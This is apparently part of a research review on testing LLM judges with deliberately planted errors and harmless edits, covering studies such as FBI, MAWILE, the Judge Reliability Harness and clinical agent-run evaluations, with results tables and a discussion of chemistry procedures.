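To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty answer, a person needs to read 13 answers if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, and 90 if 5% are. Reading 15 to 20 answers is a good way to find a fault that affects much of the data, but it can easily miss an occasional one. If 5% of answers are faulty, a person who reads 15 has only a 54% chance of seeing a faulty one.

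The calculation also assumes that the reader can recognize a faulty answer. Anyone who knows Turkish can see that a sentence stops after two words, but only a chemist is likely to notice that a "wrong" reagent would in fact work. A careful reader who isn't a chemist could therefore approve a sample of chemical controls in which many of the "errors" are harmless.

Ballı did not apply the recommendation to the English items, and admits having trusted HaluEval because of its reputation.

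### MAWILE's declared edits

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) takes a more systematic approach. It presents a tool for LLM judges that can edit the judge's prompt, its rubric, the task or the answer. For each type of edit, the tool specifies where the edit applies, how to make it, what should happen to the verdict and how to check that it is valid.

The expected verdict is either "invariant", as for a change of tone, or "directional", as for an inserted factual error. The conditions rule out predictions that would not hold. For example, MAWILE does not use directional edits on pairwise judges, because an answer that was much better to begin with may still be the better of the two after it is made worse. It also does not worsen an answer that already has the lowest score, because the score cannot go any lower.

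Only four of the 23 built-in types of edit use fixed rules, and a language model makes the rest. Some edits, such as swapping the positions of two answers, are valid by construction. Where validity depends on meaning, a separate model discards any edit that does not meet the requirements declared for it before it reaches the judge. Two other test suites for judges, FBI and the Judge Reliability Harness, include human review.

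MAWILE also has the judge grade the unedited items several times, to see how much its verdicts vary when nothing has changed. In one demonstration, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 250 conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. Its verdict changed in 4.0% of repeated gradings, and in 15.9% of cases when MAWILE listed the rubric's criteria in a different order. Without the repeated gradings, a tester might have attributed the full 15.9% to the new order.

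Whether an edit is harmless can depend on the rubric. In the same demonstration, the model that planned the test left out changes in length because the rubric rewarded depth, so a shorter answer might deserve a lower score. The judge also missed all the planted formatting errors. This may be a failure of the judge, but if the rubric gave no points for formatting, the judge was right to ignore them, and the prediction that it would catch them was wrong.

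Hassell and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the model that makes the edits, by having both Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 make the same types of edit. The table shows the percentage of directional edits for which each judge lowered its verdict. MT-Bench consists of conversations, and GSM8K of math problems that the judge marks as right or wrong.

| Dataset | Judge | Edits by Qwen3.8-Max | Edits by Kimi K3 |
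|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.4 | 68.9 |
| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 47.4 | 53.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.1 | 54.9 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.6 | 67.6 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 10.0 | 9.2 |

On the math problems, DeepSeek's detection rate differed by 19 points between editing models, although the judge and the types of edit were the same. Across all the comparisons, changing the editing model shifted detection rates by an average of 7.5 points, but shifted the results for harmless edits by only 0.5. A detection rate therefore depends on the planted errors as well as the judge. Qwen's errors may have been subtler, or more of its edits may not have introduced errors.

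The second possibility is hard to rule out. DeepSeek's verdicts on the unedited math problems were about 98% accurate, so its failure to catch between a third and half of the planted errors is surprising. Some of those edits may have left the solution correct, for example by adding an irrelevant, unsupported remark. The validator was supposed to discard edits that made nothing worse, but Hassell and colleagues do not report its accuracy, and they acknowledge that validators can introduce errors.

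### A changed text can still be a sound procedure

In chemistry, an edit made exactly as intended may still not produce an error. Suppose a procedure uses sodium hydride to remove a proton from an ordinary alcohol so that the alcohol can react with an alkyl halide. Replacing the hydride with sodium hydroxide is a real error, because hydroxide is usually too weak a base to do this well. But if the starting material is a phenol, which gives up its proton much more easily, hydroxide is often strong enough and the reaction may work. A program that compares the texts would detect the same substitution in both cases.

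Whether swapping two steps changes the result also depends on what the steps do. Suppose a chemist adds sodium hydride to start a reaction and adds water at the end to destroy any leftover hydride. Swapping the two additions ruins the procedure, because the water would consume the hydride before it could start the reaction. But if a procedure dissolves two stable solids in the same solvent before anything reacts, their order usually doesn't matter.

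Patent records suggest that some differences in order are harmless. Vaucher, Schwaller and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring experimental procedures from text-based representations of chemical reactions*, found 326,929 reactions that appeared more than once in their patent data. For 47,299 of these, the lists of actions were not all identical. Some differed only in wording, but others reported equal success with a different temperature, duration or order of adding the compounds. Vaucher and colleagues caution that some of these records may be inaccurate or even false, so they don't prove that any particular change is safe.

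*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) takes a stricter view, arguing that even small violations of order usually make a laboratory protocol unusable. Its strict measure of order therefore rejects every reordering. This is a cautious way to score protocols, but it would be a poor way to validate negative controls, because it would count swapping the two solids as an error. The measure also accepts a protocol that omits a step if the remaining steps are in order, although a missing step can do far more damage than a harmless swap.

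Recipe researchers consider whether order matters for each pair of steps. *MATEO* (2026), for example, includes one pair in which the cook must grate lemon zest before adding it to a sauce, and another in which the two steps add separate ingredients and can come in either order. *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps* (2025) likewise separates recipes in which every step depends on the previous one from those that allow some freedom in the order, such as making the sauce before or after cooking the meat.

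Models have not always been good at telling harmless swaps of steps from harmful ones. *CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell if one recipe step had to come before another. Without examples, the best model scored 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the models too often answered that the order mattered. Current models are probably better, but a validator with this tendency would approve harmless swaps as planted errors.

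The numbered mixtures in QFANG's procedures also don't show whether the order of two steps matters, because the numbers record the order in which someone did the work, which may not be the only order that succeeds. If one step adds a solid to Mixture 1 to get Mixture 2 and the next adds another solid to Mixture 2, the second step appears to depend on the first, even if a chemist could add the solids in either order.

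The average score of 39.7 for swapped steps does not show that most of the swaps were real errors, because the score comes from the same judge that the controls are supposed to validate. A judge that simply rewards closeness to the reference would mark down harmless swaps too.

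## Do judges mark down planted errors, and worse errors more?

Liu and colleagues report only average scores for their controls, so it is unclear how often their judge failed to mark down an error. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) counted these misses in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. Their benchmark, FBI, contains 2,400 altered answers, of which 1,884 have a planted error from one of 22 categories and 516 have only harmless changes. On average, the judges missed more than half of the errors.

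The judges date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current models, so that figure is out of date. The study is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on the type of error, the grading method and what counts as a miss.

### How FBI tests a judge

The questions test long-form writing, factual knowledge, instruction following, or reasoning, and the reasoning questions are mostly math. GPT-4-Turbo's answers served as the references, and the researchers checked only a quarter of them by hand. They argue that the quality of these answers is not critical, since adding an error to an answer should lower its score. That is reasonable when a judge scores the original and corrupted answers separately, but less so when the judge is given the original as the correct answer.

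GPT-4-Turbo also planted the errors, following separate instructions for each category. It sometimes planted the wrong kind of error or described an error it had not made. Graduate students therefore compared every altered answer with its original and accepted a planted error only if it deserved a lower score. Changes that deserved no penalty went into the harmless set, along with paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro. People checked a sample of these paraphrases.

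The five judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading. The study used three grading methods, each with its own definition of a miss:

- In single-answer grading, the judge scores the original and the altered answer separately, without a reference. It misses the error if the altered answer doesn't score lower.
- In pairwise grading, the judge sees both answers, once in each order. It misses the error unless it prefers the original both times.
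- In reference-guided grading, the judge scores the altered answer out of 10 and sees the original as the reference. It misses the error if it gives a perfect 10. (One table caption in the paper has this backwards, but the main text and the numbers agree on this definition.)

The table shows GPT-4-Turbo's results with the prompts that Doddapaneni and colleagues selected as best for single-answer and pairwise grading. The last row gives the share of harmless changes that affected the verdict, which should be zero.

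| Type of change | Single answer (%) | Pairwise (%) | With reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All long-form errors, missed | 57 | 64 | 26 |
| All factual errors, missed | 54 | 42 | 11 |
| All instruction errors, missed | 57 | 61 | 49 |
| All reasoning errors, missed | 25 | 32 | 4 |
| Wrong entity, missed | 51 | 28 | 9 |
| Wrong fact from the same context, missed | 51 | 39 | 1 |
| Removed fact, missed | 64 | 87 | 52 |
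| Wrong chronology, missed | 75 | 97 | 66 |
| Ignored sequence, missed | 59 | 98 | 80 |
| Harmless change, affected the verdict | 29 | 28 | 37 |

### Allowing for false alarms

The reference seems to help a lot, especially with facts and math. But part of the improvement comes from counting any score below 10 as catching the error when the judge has a reference. GPT-4-Turbo also scored 37% of the harmless variants below 10, and a judge that took a point off 37% of all answers at random would "catch" 37% of the errors.

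A simple correction is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, which gives the factor $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ in the formula from Lee and colleagues. For factual errors, the difference is 17 points without a reference (46 minus 29) and 52 points with one (89 minus 37), so the reference still helps a lot. For errors in following instructions, it is 14 points either way. The correction is rough because the harmless variants used to measure false alarms come from all four kinds of question.

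The correction matters even more for Llama 3. With a reference, it missed only 1% to 5% of the errors in each of the four groups, the best result of any judge by the study's measure. But it gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless variants, just 12 points more than for answers with factual errors. Doddapaneni and colleagues noticed the problem and describe Llama 3 as a stringent judge that rarely gives full marks when it has a reference. Prometheus 2 did worse, giving full marks to 62% of the answers with factual errors and only 38% of the harmless variants.

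Correcting for false alarms also casts doubt on Doddapaneni and colleagues' suggestion that extra criteria may not help a judge find subtle errors. Without a reference, GPT-4-Turbo missed 73% of factual errors when its prompt included a rubric, compared with 54% for the plain prompt. But the rubric also reduced false alarms from 29% to 4%. Detections therefore exceeded false alarms by 23 percentage points with the rubric and 17 without it, so the judge with the rubric was slightly better at telling factual errors from harmless changes.

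The rubric caught fewer errors, possibly because its scale ran only from 1 to 3. A judge could detect a small error and still not deduct a point, since one point was half of the available range. Extending the scale to 5 improved detection slightly.

### Wrong substances and swapped steps

FBI has no chemical procedures, but some of its categories resemble the errors Liu and colleagues planted. The categories closest to a wrong reagent are a wrong entity, such as "London" in place of "Poland", and a wrong fact from the same context, such as "magnetism" in place of "electricity". The categories closest to swapped steps are errors in the chronological or logical order of a long answer, and answers that ignore a sequence the question explicitly asked for.

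With a reference, GPT-4-Turbo gave less than full marks to 91% of the answers with a wrong entity and 99% of those with a wrong fact from the same context, but to only 34% of those with chronology errors and 20% of those with sequence errors. It also took points off 37% of the harmless variants, so these results give no sign that it noticed errors of order, even though it could compare each answer with the original.

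Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 judge, by contrast, penalized swapped steps almost as heavily as wrong reagents. This is probably partly because GPT-5 is a much stronger model. Order also matters more in a synthesis than in a typical essay, and the numbered mixtures may have made the swaps easy to spot. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each of these factors contributed.

FBI also includes omissions, an error that Liu and colleagues did not test. Even with the reference answer, GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 52% of the answers that lacked an important fact. In a synthesis, the equivalent would be a missing wash or quench.

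### Errors that a judge mentions but doesn't penalize

A judge can write that an answer contains a mistake and still give it the same score as the original. To count such cases, Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo read the judge's explanations for errors that its scores had missed. With the plain single-answer prompt, GPT-4-Turbo missed 904 errors but mentioned a mistake in its explanation for 140 of them (about 15%).

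The share was higher when the prompt specified what the judge should look for. One prompt for factual questions asked it to grade for hallucination (made-up content). With that prompt, the judge missed 356 errors, but its explanations reported a mistake in 111 of those cases (31%). These shares could be too high, because GPT-3.5-Turbo checked only whether an explanation reported some mistake, not whether it was the planted one.

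In these cases the judge found a fault but either treated it as not worth a deduction or failed to apply one. A clearer rule about deductions might fix that, but it would not help with the other 85% of misses under the plain prompt, where the explanation mentions no mistake.

### Scientific and clinical tests since 2025

Newer judges do better on planted errors in scientific text, at least when they have a reference. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BIOME-Bench*, tested Qwen3-32B as a judge of explanations in molecular biology, such as how blocking one enzyme reduces the formation of cells that break down bone. The judge compared each explanation with a reference and scored it from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Paraphrases of the references averaged 4.89, while fluent versions with the wrong molecules or relations between them averaged 2.82.

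The errors also lowered the factuality score most, as they should. It dropped from 5.00 to 2.21, while the score for covering the right biological effects dropped only from 4.66 to 3.44. Since the lowest possible score is 1, the explanations lost about 53% of the points that they could lose. That is close to the 57% lost to a wrong reagent in the study by Liu and colleagues, although the errors and rubrics differ too much for a direct comparison. Wei and colleagues, too, report only averages.

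*DongYuan* (2026), which presents a system for diagnosing digestive disorders with both Chinese and Western medicine, found a smaller effect. Altering important medical details in expert-validated answers lowered the judge's score by 38.3% compared with paraphrases. Subtle errors about contraindications (conditions that make a treatment unsafe) lowered the score for safety and efficacy by 29.7%. The paper describes the overall result as strong sensitivity, even though it says strong discrimination requires a drop of more than 40%.

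*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tests judges on runs by AI agents that work in electronic health records, for example by looking up a laboratory result and then ordering medication. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs and made 416 copies with one planted error each. Six open-weight judges then decided whether each run contained an error. They did not see the correct run, so they had to find the error from the task, the agent's actions and the patient's records.

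The main measure is the same difference between detections and false alarms. Here it is exact, because Ghafouri compares every faulty run with its own correct version:

$$\Delta = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{its correct version}).$$

When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs, and $\Delta$ was close to zero. No judge could have done better on most of the errors with only this information. For example, if an agent skips a laboratory check but gives the same final answer, the judge sees the same text for the correct and faulty runs. When the judges saw the full run, including the responses from the health record, $\Delta$ rose to 0.75.

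Adding the records to the list of the agent's actions made the biggest difference, raising $\Delta$ by 0.39. Adding the agent's own reasoning brought no overall benefit and lowered $\Delta$ by 0.18 for errors in which the agent misreported a clinical value.

With the full run, the judges caught 84% of the errors on average. They caught between 93% and 99% of wrong patients, tenfold dose errors, wrong units and wrong medical codes. These are the clinical errors most like a wrong reagent, and the judges found them without a reference. The judges are models from 2025, and none was the strongest available when the study came out.

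Misreported values were much harder to catch, and the judges caught only 49% of them. Some misses resemble the ones in FBI where the judge mentioned a mistake but did not penalize it. In nine of the 40 explanations Ghafouri reviewed for "safe" verdicts, the judge acknowledged that the agent's value contradicted the patient's record.

The detection rate alone can be misleading. The judges flagged 95% of runs with skipped laboratory checks, one of the higher rates in the study. But $\Delta$ was no more than 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the corresponding correct runs.

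### Omissions

GPT-4-Turbo had trouble with removed facts in 2024, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that judges still have trouble with omissions. The study tested judges on AI-written notes on medical consultations, using 495 pairs of a sound note and a copy with one error. The error was a missing fact in 293 copies and an added or altered fact in the other 202. The judge read the consultation transcript along with each note.

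Fox and colleagues counted how often the judge scored the flawed note below the sound one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Across eight judge designs, the judges did this 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions. Rewording the prompt, combining several votes and optimizing the prompt automatically mostly made the judges stricter or more lenient, but not much better at distinguishing flawed notes from sound ones.

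Their explanation is that a missing fact leaves no text for the judge to check. The judge can compare an altered dose with the transcript, but to find a missing allergy, it has to check whether the note includes every fact in the transcript. Judges did better when Fox and colleagues made them list the facts first and then look for each one in the note. Even so, the most sensitive version caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it falsely flagged 6.2% of the sound notes.

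Doctors do not seem to have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as planted objective errors.

A judge with a reference has an easier task, because the reference already lists what the answer should contain. The FBI results suggest that a reference isn't enough if the judge is only given a general instruction to compare the two texts, although GPT-4-Turbo is too old to show whether this holds for current models. A judge that catches wrong reagents and swapped steps could therefore still miss an omitted step.

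### Does a worse error cost more?

Planted errors range from minor ones, such as a misspelling, to crude ones, such as the label flip in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which inverts an answer so that the judge's verdict should change. A useful judge should deduct more for the label flip than for the misspelling.

FBI (Doddapaneni et al.) gives some evidence on this by reporting how many points GPT-4-Turbo took off when it had a reference. The table shows the distribution of scores for several types of error.

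| Planted error | 10 (%) | 9 (%) | 8 (%) | Below 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 14 | 72 | 4 | 10 |
| Opposite of a fact | 0 | 12 | 4 | 84 |
| Wrong entity | 9 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Removed fact | 52 | 26 | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong chronology | 66 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Ignored sequence | 80 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The judge's penalties were sensible for errors in what the text said. It usually deducted one point for a misspelling and at least three for stating the opposite of a fact. Its penalties for missing facts were much less sensible. These facts were critical to the answer, but the judge usually deducted less for omitting one than for a misspelling.

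This comparison mixes severity with type, since a misspelling and a reversed fact are different kinds of error. A better test would plant the same type of error at several levels of severity. Liu and colleagues come closest to this. Their procedures with two errors scored about 12 points lower than those with one.

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, varies the strength of the edits more systematically. The benchmark makes five types of edit, each at strengths of 0.3 and 0.6:

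- Truncation removes that fraction of the sentences from the end of the answer.
- Shuffling uses the strength as the probability of reordering sentences.
- Number corruption changes numbers by random amounts.
- Entity removal deletes names and similar words.
- Padding adds repeated sentences, which makes the answer longer but no better.

The strength doesn't always have the intended effect. The printed formula for padding adds $\lceil s(0.5 + s) \rceil$ repeated sentences, where $s$ is the strength and the brackets mean rounding up, so strengths of 0.3 and 0.6 both add one sentence. Entity removal relies partly on capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have. Corrupting numbers leaves an answer unchanged if it contains none.

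The judge, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, compared each reference with its damaged copy in both orders. It preferred the reference in 83.5% of comparisons in Hindi, 81.5% in English, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. In Swahili it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 48% of the pairs, about what random choices would produce.

KC combines these results into a reliability score. Let $a$ be the share of verdicts for the reference, $c$ the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders, $d$ the difference in the reference's success rate between the two orders, and $v$ the share of padded answers that the judge prefers. The score is

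$$R = (0.6a + 0.4c)\,(1 - 0.8|d|)\,\bigl(1 - 0.7\max(0,\, 2v - 1)\bigr).$$

The score is 0.714 in Hindi, 0.700 in English, 0.695 in Arabic and 0.550 in Swahili. KC recommends a minimum of 0.65. The judge never preferred the padded answer in more than a quarter of cases, so the last factor is 1 and doesn't change the score. The study used only ten references per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

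These results don't show whether stronger damage affects the judge's choices, because KC pools the two strengths. Reporting them separately would show whether the judge picks the reference more often when the copy is worse, though not the size of the penalty.

### Damage on a scale from 0 to 5

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite each reference at one of six levels of damage, from 0 for a paraphrase to 5 for severe hallucination. The better a metric is, the more closely its scores should follow the levels. The paper checks the results against human judgments. It tests automatic metrics such as BLEU, but the method could in principle apply to LLM judges too.

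They measure this with Spearman's correlation, written $\rho$, which compares two rankings and ranges from −1 to 1. Let $s_i$ be the scores that metric $i$ gives to the damaged texts and $\ell$ their damage levels. The metric's result on the artificial data is

$$r_{\text{syn},i} = \rho(s_i, -\ell).$$

The minus sign is there because a higher level means a worse text. Eigler and colleagues also calculate $r_{\text{hum},i}$, the correlation between the metric's scores and human ratings of real system outputs. They then compare the two lists of results across all the metrics:

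$$MC = \rho(r_{\text{hum}}, r_{\text{syn}}).$$

If $MC$ is close to 1, the metrics that follow the damage levels best also agree best with people. A researcher could then use the damaged texts to choose a metric without collecting human ratings.

This worked well for questions about local knowledge in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian, where the best results were 0.956, 0.955 and 0.821 respectively. On another question-answering dataset, $MC$ was 0.872 when Qwen 3 30B corrupted the answers but only 0.211 when Llama 4 Scout did so with the same instructions. The choice of editing model can matter a great deal, as with the edits that Hassell and colleagues compared.

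The results ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 for summaries and were mostly weak for translation. Translation from Czech to Ukrainian seemed to be an exception, with values from 0.79 to 0.95, while most values for the other language pairs were between about 0.3 and 0.5. Eigler and colleagues attribute the high values partly to a technical fault. One family of metrics discarded Cyrillic letters and so failed on Ukrainian text, and obviously bad metrics make any ranking easier to reproduce.

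BLEU did especially badly. On the Czech questions, the version that uses sequences of up to four words had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings. Its correlation with the damage levels was between −0.30 and 0.03, depending on the model that did the damage and its prompt. The best version of chrF, which compares short sequences of letters, reached 0.67 with human ratings and 0.43 to 0.53 with the damage levels. BLEU probably did badly because it can penalize a paraphrase at least as much as a wrong fact, as in the sodium hydroxide example.

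A high $MC$ is only indirect evidence that the levels are right. The model that did the damage was told to produce, say, level 3, but the study does not report whether people would rate the result as worse than level 2. Applying the method to LLM judges would add another problem, which Eigler and colleagues call circularity. If the same model damages the texts and judges them, its criteria for serious damage affect both steps.

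### Severity according to people

The severity of a chemical or medical error depends on its consequences, which may have little to do with how much text changed. Ghafouri therefore assigned each error one of four harm levels, using fixed rules based on a classification of medication errors. The lowest covers departures from procedure with no plausible effect on the patient, and the highest covers permanent harm or death.

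$\Delta$ was 0.16 higher for the most harmful errors than for the rest. However, only 12 errors were in the most harmful group, and nine of those were tenfold overdoses, which judges catch easily. The higher $\Delta$ may therefore reflect the type of error more than its severity.

Dose errors allow a fairer comparison because an overdose and an underdose each change the dose by a factor of ten, but Ghafouri's rules rate the overdose as more harmful. There were nine errors of each kind, so the six judges gave 108 verdicts on them. The reported detection rate of 93% means they missed seven or eight, of which four were overdoses and three or four were underdoses. On these small numbers, the judges showed no sign of catching the more dangerous error more often. All four missed overdoses came from MedGemma 27B, a model with additional medical training.

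Harm levels are a matter of judgment, and Ghafouri notes that no clinician reviewed the ones in the study. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same medical details, the models agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two models from different companies reached 0.66. Any test of graded severity therefore needs to define severity.

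Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, used people's judgments to define how severe an error is. They changed one character in short Chinese descriptions of images, so that each description gave the wrong age, gender, clothing color or type of clothing for a person in the image. In one part of the experiment, 25 students and four language models compared each faulty description with a correct one and scored it from 0 to 100.

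The students scored descriptions with the wrong gender about 25 points lower than those with the wrong age, and those with the wrong color about 12 points lower. All four models also scored gender errors lowest, but none showed a statistically significant difference between color and age errors. GPT-4o gave descriptions with the wrong age about 78 points on average, while the students gave them about 51. These are everyday descriptions and older models, so the results are weak evidence about chemistry. But they show that a judge can notice every error and agree with people about the worst type, and still deduct far too few points.

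The scoring scale can also hide differences in severity. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades factual errors on nine levels, from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. In a pilot study, the human rater seldom used four of the intermediate levels, and the LLM judges used them even less. A scale with many levels may therefore be less precise than it looks.

Judges may also use less of the scale than people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), LLM judges scored essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, from 0 to 1,000. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. This made the gap between the two groups 278 points smaller than in the human marks. Even a perfect judge would narrow the gap somewhat, because some of the lowest human marks are too harsh and some of the highest are too generous. If judges of laboratory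 procedures compress their scores in the same way, they will deduct fewer points for a serious error than a human grader would.

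## Do judges leave harmless changes alone?

A judge that marks down planted errors may also mark down changes that leave an answer just as good. In FBI, GPT-4-Turbo took points off 37% of the harmless variants when it had a reference, and in the QFANG study, the GPT-5 judge gave the oracle control 90.5 points on average. Neither figure shows which kinds of harmless change lower the score most.

*Judge Reliability Harness* tests several kinds of harmless changes separately. Sunishchal Dev and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, released this open-source library in February 2026 for testing any judge model together with its rubric. They also report preliminary experiments with four judges on each of four benchmarks.

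### The tests in the library

RAND's *Reliability Tests*, a page of the library's documentation, defines each test:

- The label flip rewrites an answer so that it contradicts the original but keeps the same topic, tone and structure.
- Three layout tests change only the spacing. They add blank lines between sentences or paragraphs, extra spaces within sentences, or indentation at the start of lines.
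- The paraphrase test rewrites the answer with synonyms, a different order or equivalent expressions.
- Two length tests expand the answer with more explanation or condense it, while keeping the facts.
- The repeat-run tests give the judge the same answer several times.
- The ordinal test is for rubrics with several score levels. A model writes new answers that should each earn a particular score, using real answers as examples.

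The label flip is a negative control. The layout, paraphrase and length tests resemble oracle controls, but they also include poor answers, whose scores should stay low.

A language model makes the edits, including spacing changes. This adds an unnecessary risk of unintended edits, since a short program could insert blank lines and another could confirm that nothing else changed. In the ordinal test, a validator model checks that each new answer matches its intended score. An example configuration in RAND's *User Guide* uses GPT-4o mini both to write and to validate the answers, so one misreading of the rubric could affect both steps.

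The library also has a review screen where a person can accept, reject or correct each altered answer before the judge grades it. If the tester turns this off, the library accepts every altered answer as it is.

### Results on essays and safety benchmarks

The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025 or earlier. They scored student essays in the PERSUADE collection on a scale of 1 to 6 and gave each answer from the safety benchmarks HarmBench and FORTRESS one of two verdicts. The table shows the four judges' average accuracy, with the lowest and highest individual accuracies in parentheses.

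| Change to the answer | PERSUADE essays (%) | HarmBench (%) | FORTRESS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeat runs) | 37.5 (20–70) | 68.2 (38–85) | 83.3 (75–90) |
| Blank lines | 35.0 (20–50) | 61.7 (53–80) | 72.5 (60–80) |
| Extra spaces | 52.5 (50–60) | 55.0 (40–93) | 82.5 (70–100) |
| Indentation | 40.0 (40–40) | 50.0 (40–67) | 80.0 (70–90) |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 (50–70) | 71.7 (67–80) | 57.5 (40–70) |
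| Longer | 42.5 (20–60) | 76.7 (73–80) | 65.0 (60–70) |
| Shorter | 47.5 (30–60) | not reported | 72.5 (60–90) |
| Label flip | not reported | 63.3 (53–80) | 50.0 (30–70) |
| New answer written for a given score | 68.0 (58–77) | not reported | not reported |

These figures do not show how often a change altered a judge's verdict, because the library compares each verdict with an expected one, not with the judge's verdict on the original. In the documented setups for the essays and HarmBench, the expected verdict is a human label. If a human gave an essay 4 points and a judge gives it 3 both with and without extra blank lines, the judge fails the test even though the blank lines made no difference.

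Accuracy on unchanged answers is therefore the natural baseline, and it weakens one of Dev and colleagues' main conclusions, that layout changes reduce reliability more than wording changes do. The raw averages for paraphrase and layout support this conclusion on the essays and HarmBench, but on FORTRESS paraphrase was the most damaging of the harmless changes. Compared with the baseline, only the HarmBench results support it. On the essays, the judges matched the human score just 37.5% of the time with no change, and only blank lines produced a lower average, by 2.5 points. With indentation, all four judges scored exactly 40%, which was Gemini 2.5 Pro's lowest result on any essay test but still above the average for unchanged essays.

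Most tests also used only ten items, so a single item changes a judge's accuracy by ten percentage points. A judge that gets six out of ten right has a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to 83%, which is wide enough to cover most of the differences in the table. Averaging over four judges gives limited help because a badly made edit can count against all four. The baseline has the same weakness, and the library sets the baseline's sample separately, so it may not contain the same items as the other tests.

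When the essays had extra spaces, the judges missed the human score in 47.5% of gradings, by about one point on average. When the essays were paraphrased, they missed it less often, in 40% of gradings, but by more, about 2.4 points. Overall, paraphrasing caused larger errors than extra spaces or indentation, and only blank lines caused larger ones.

Some of the paraphrases may deserve their different scores. A language model that rewrites a weak student essay will probably improve its grammar and style, which count in essay grading. The original's human score is then wrong for the paraphrase. A paraphrased laboratory procedure is less likely to have this problem if the rubric gives no points for style.

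The judges did best on the essays a model had written to earn a particular score. They matched the intended score 68% of the time and were off by about a third of a point on average. These essays may be clearer examples of each level than real ones. But a language model also set and checked the intended scores, so the result is weak evidence that the judges would agree with human graders.

On FORTRESS, the judges averaged 50% accuracy on answers altered by the label flip, no better than guessing between the two verdicts. They may have overlooked the contradictions, or some of the flips may not have reversed the correct verdict.

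No judge was the most reliable on every dataset, and a higher price did not mean better results. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four, had the highest average accuracy on both HarmBench and FORTRESS and was less than a point behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on the essays.

### Typos and padding

The RAND layout tests change only spacing, so they do not show how judges treat typos. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tests spelling errors. The paper's system grades short answers about workplace and study situations, such as how two students should settle a dispute over a group project. GPT-5-series models identify relevant features in each answer, and a statistical model trained on human ratings turns those features into a score from 1 to 5, which is not supposed to depend on spelling.

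Walsh and Ivan changed, deleted or inserted random letters in 545 answers. The average score fell from 3.11 for the originals to 2.98 when each character had a 30% chance of being wrong, although the text was barely legible. With a 40% chance, it fell to 2.24. Ordinary typos are far rarer, so they would be unlikely to affect this system much.

That result does not carry over directly to chemical procedures. Inserting random letters rarely changes the meaning of advice about teamwork, but inserting one letter can turn NaH into NaOH. A judge of procedures should ignore a misspelled "overnight" and penalize a typo that names the wrong substance. A test that adds typos at random would include both kinds, so some answers meant as oracle controls would actually be negative controls.

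Walsh and Ivan also tested padding. Adding a sentence that restated the situation made the answers 77% longer and left the average score almost unchanged, at 3.12. Repeating the whole answer lowered it to 2.82. Adding a stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental raised it slightly, to 3.28, but that phrase adds some relevant content. In the RAND experiments, longer answers had no consistent effect either. Accuracy was higher than with unchanged answers on HarmBench and lower on FORTRESS.

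### Equal accuracy, opposite mistakes

The fourth RAND benchmark, AgentHarm, consists of transcripts of AI agents at work, and the library makes both kinds of control for it. According to RAND's *Agentic Mode Guide*, one model reads the transcript and the rubric and plans which of the agent's messages to change, and another rewrites them one at a time. The rewrites are meant to break a rule in the rubric if the transcript is being degraded, or to satisfy the rubric if it is being improved, in which case a verifier model checks the result. If the original already passes the verifier's check, the library can use it as is, so some of the "improved" transcripts may be unchanged.

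The judges graded 16 transcripts of each kind, with Claude Opus 4.5 in place of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Judge | Improved transcripts accepted (%) | Degraded transcripts rejected (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.75 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.75 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.75 | 68.75 | 81.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 87.5 | 81.25 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same overall accuracy but tend to make opposite mistakes. Opus accepted 15 of the 16 improved transcripts but missed five of the degraded ones. Gemini missed only two degraded transcripts but rejected four improved ones.

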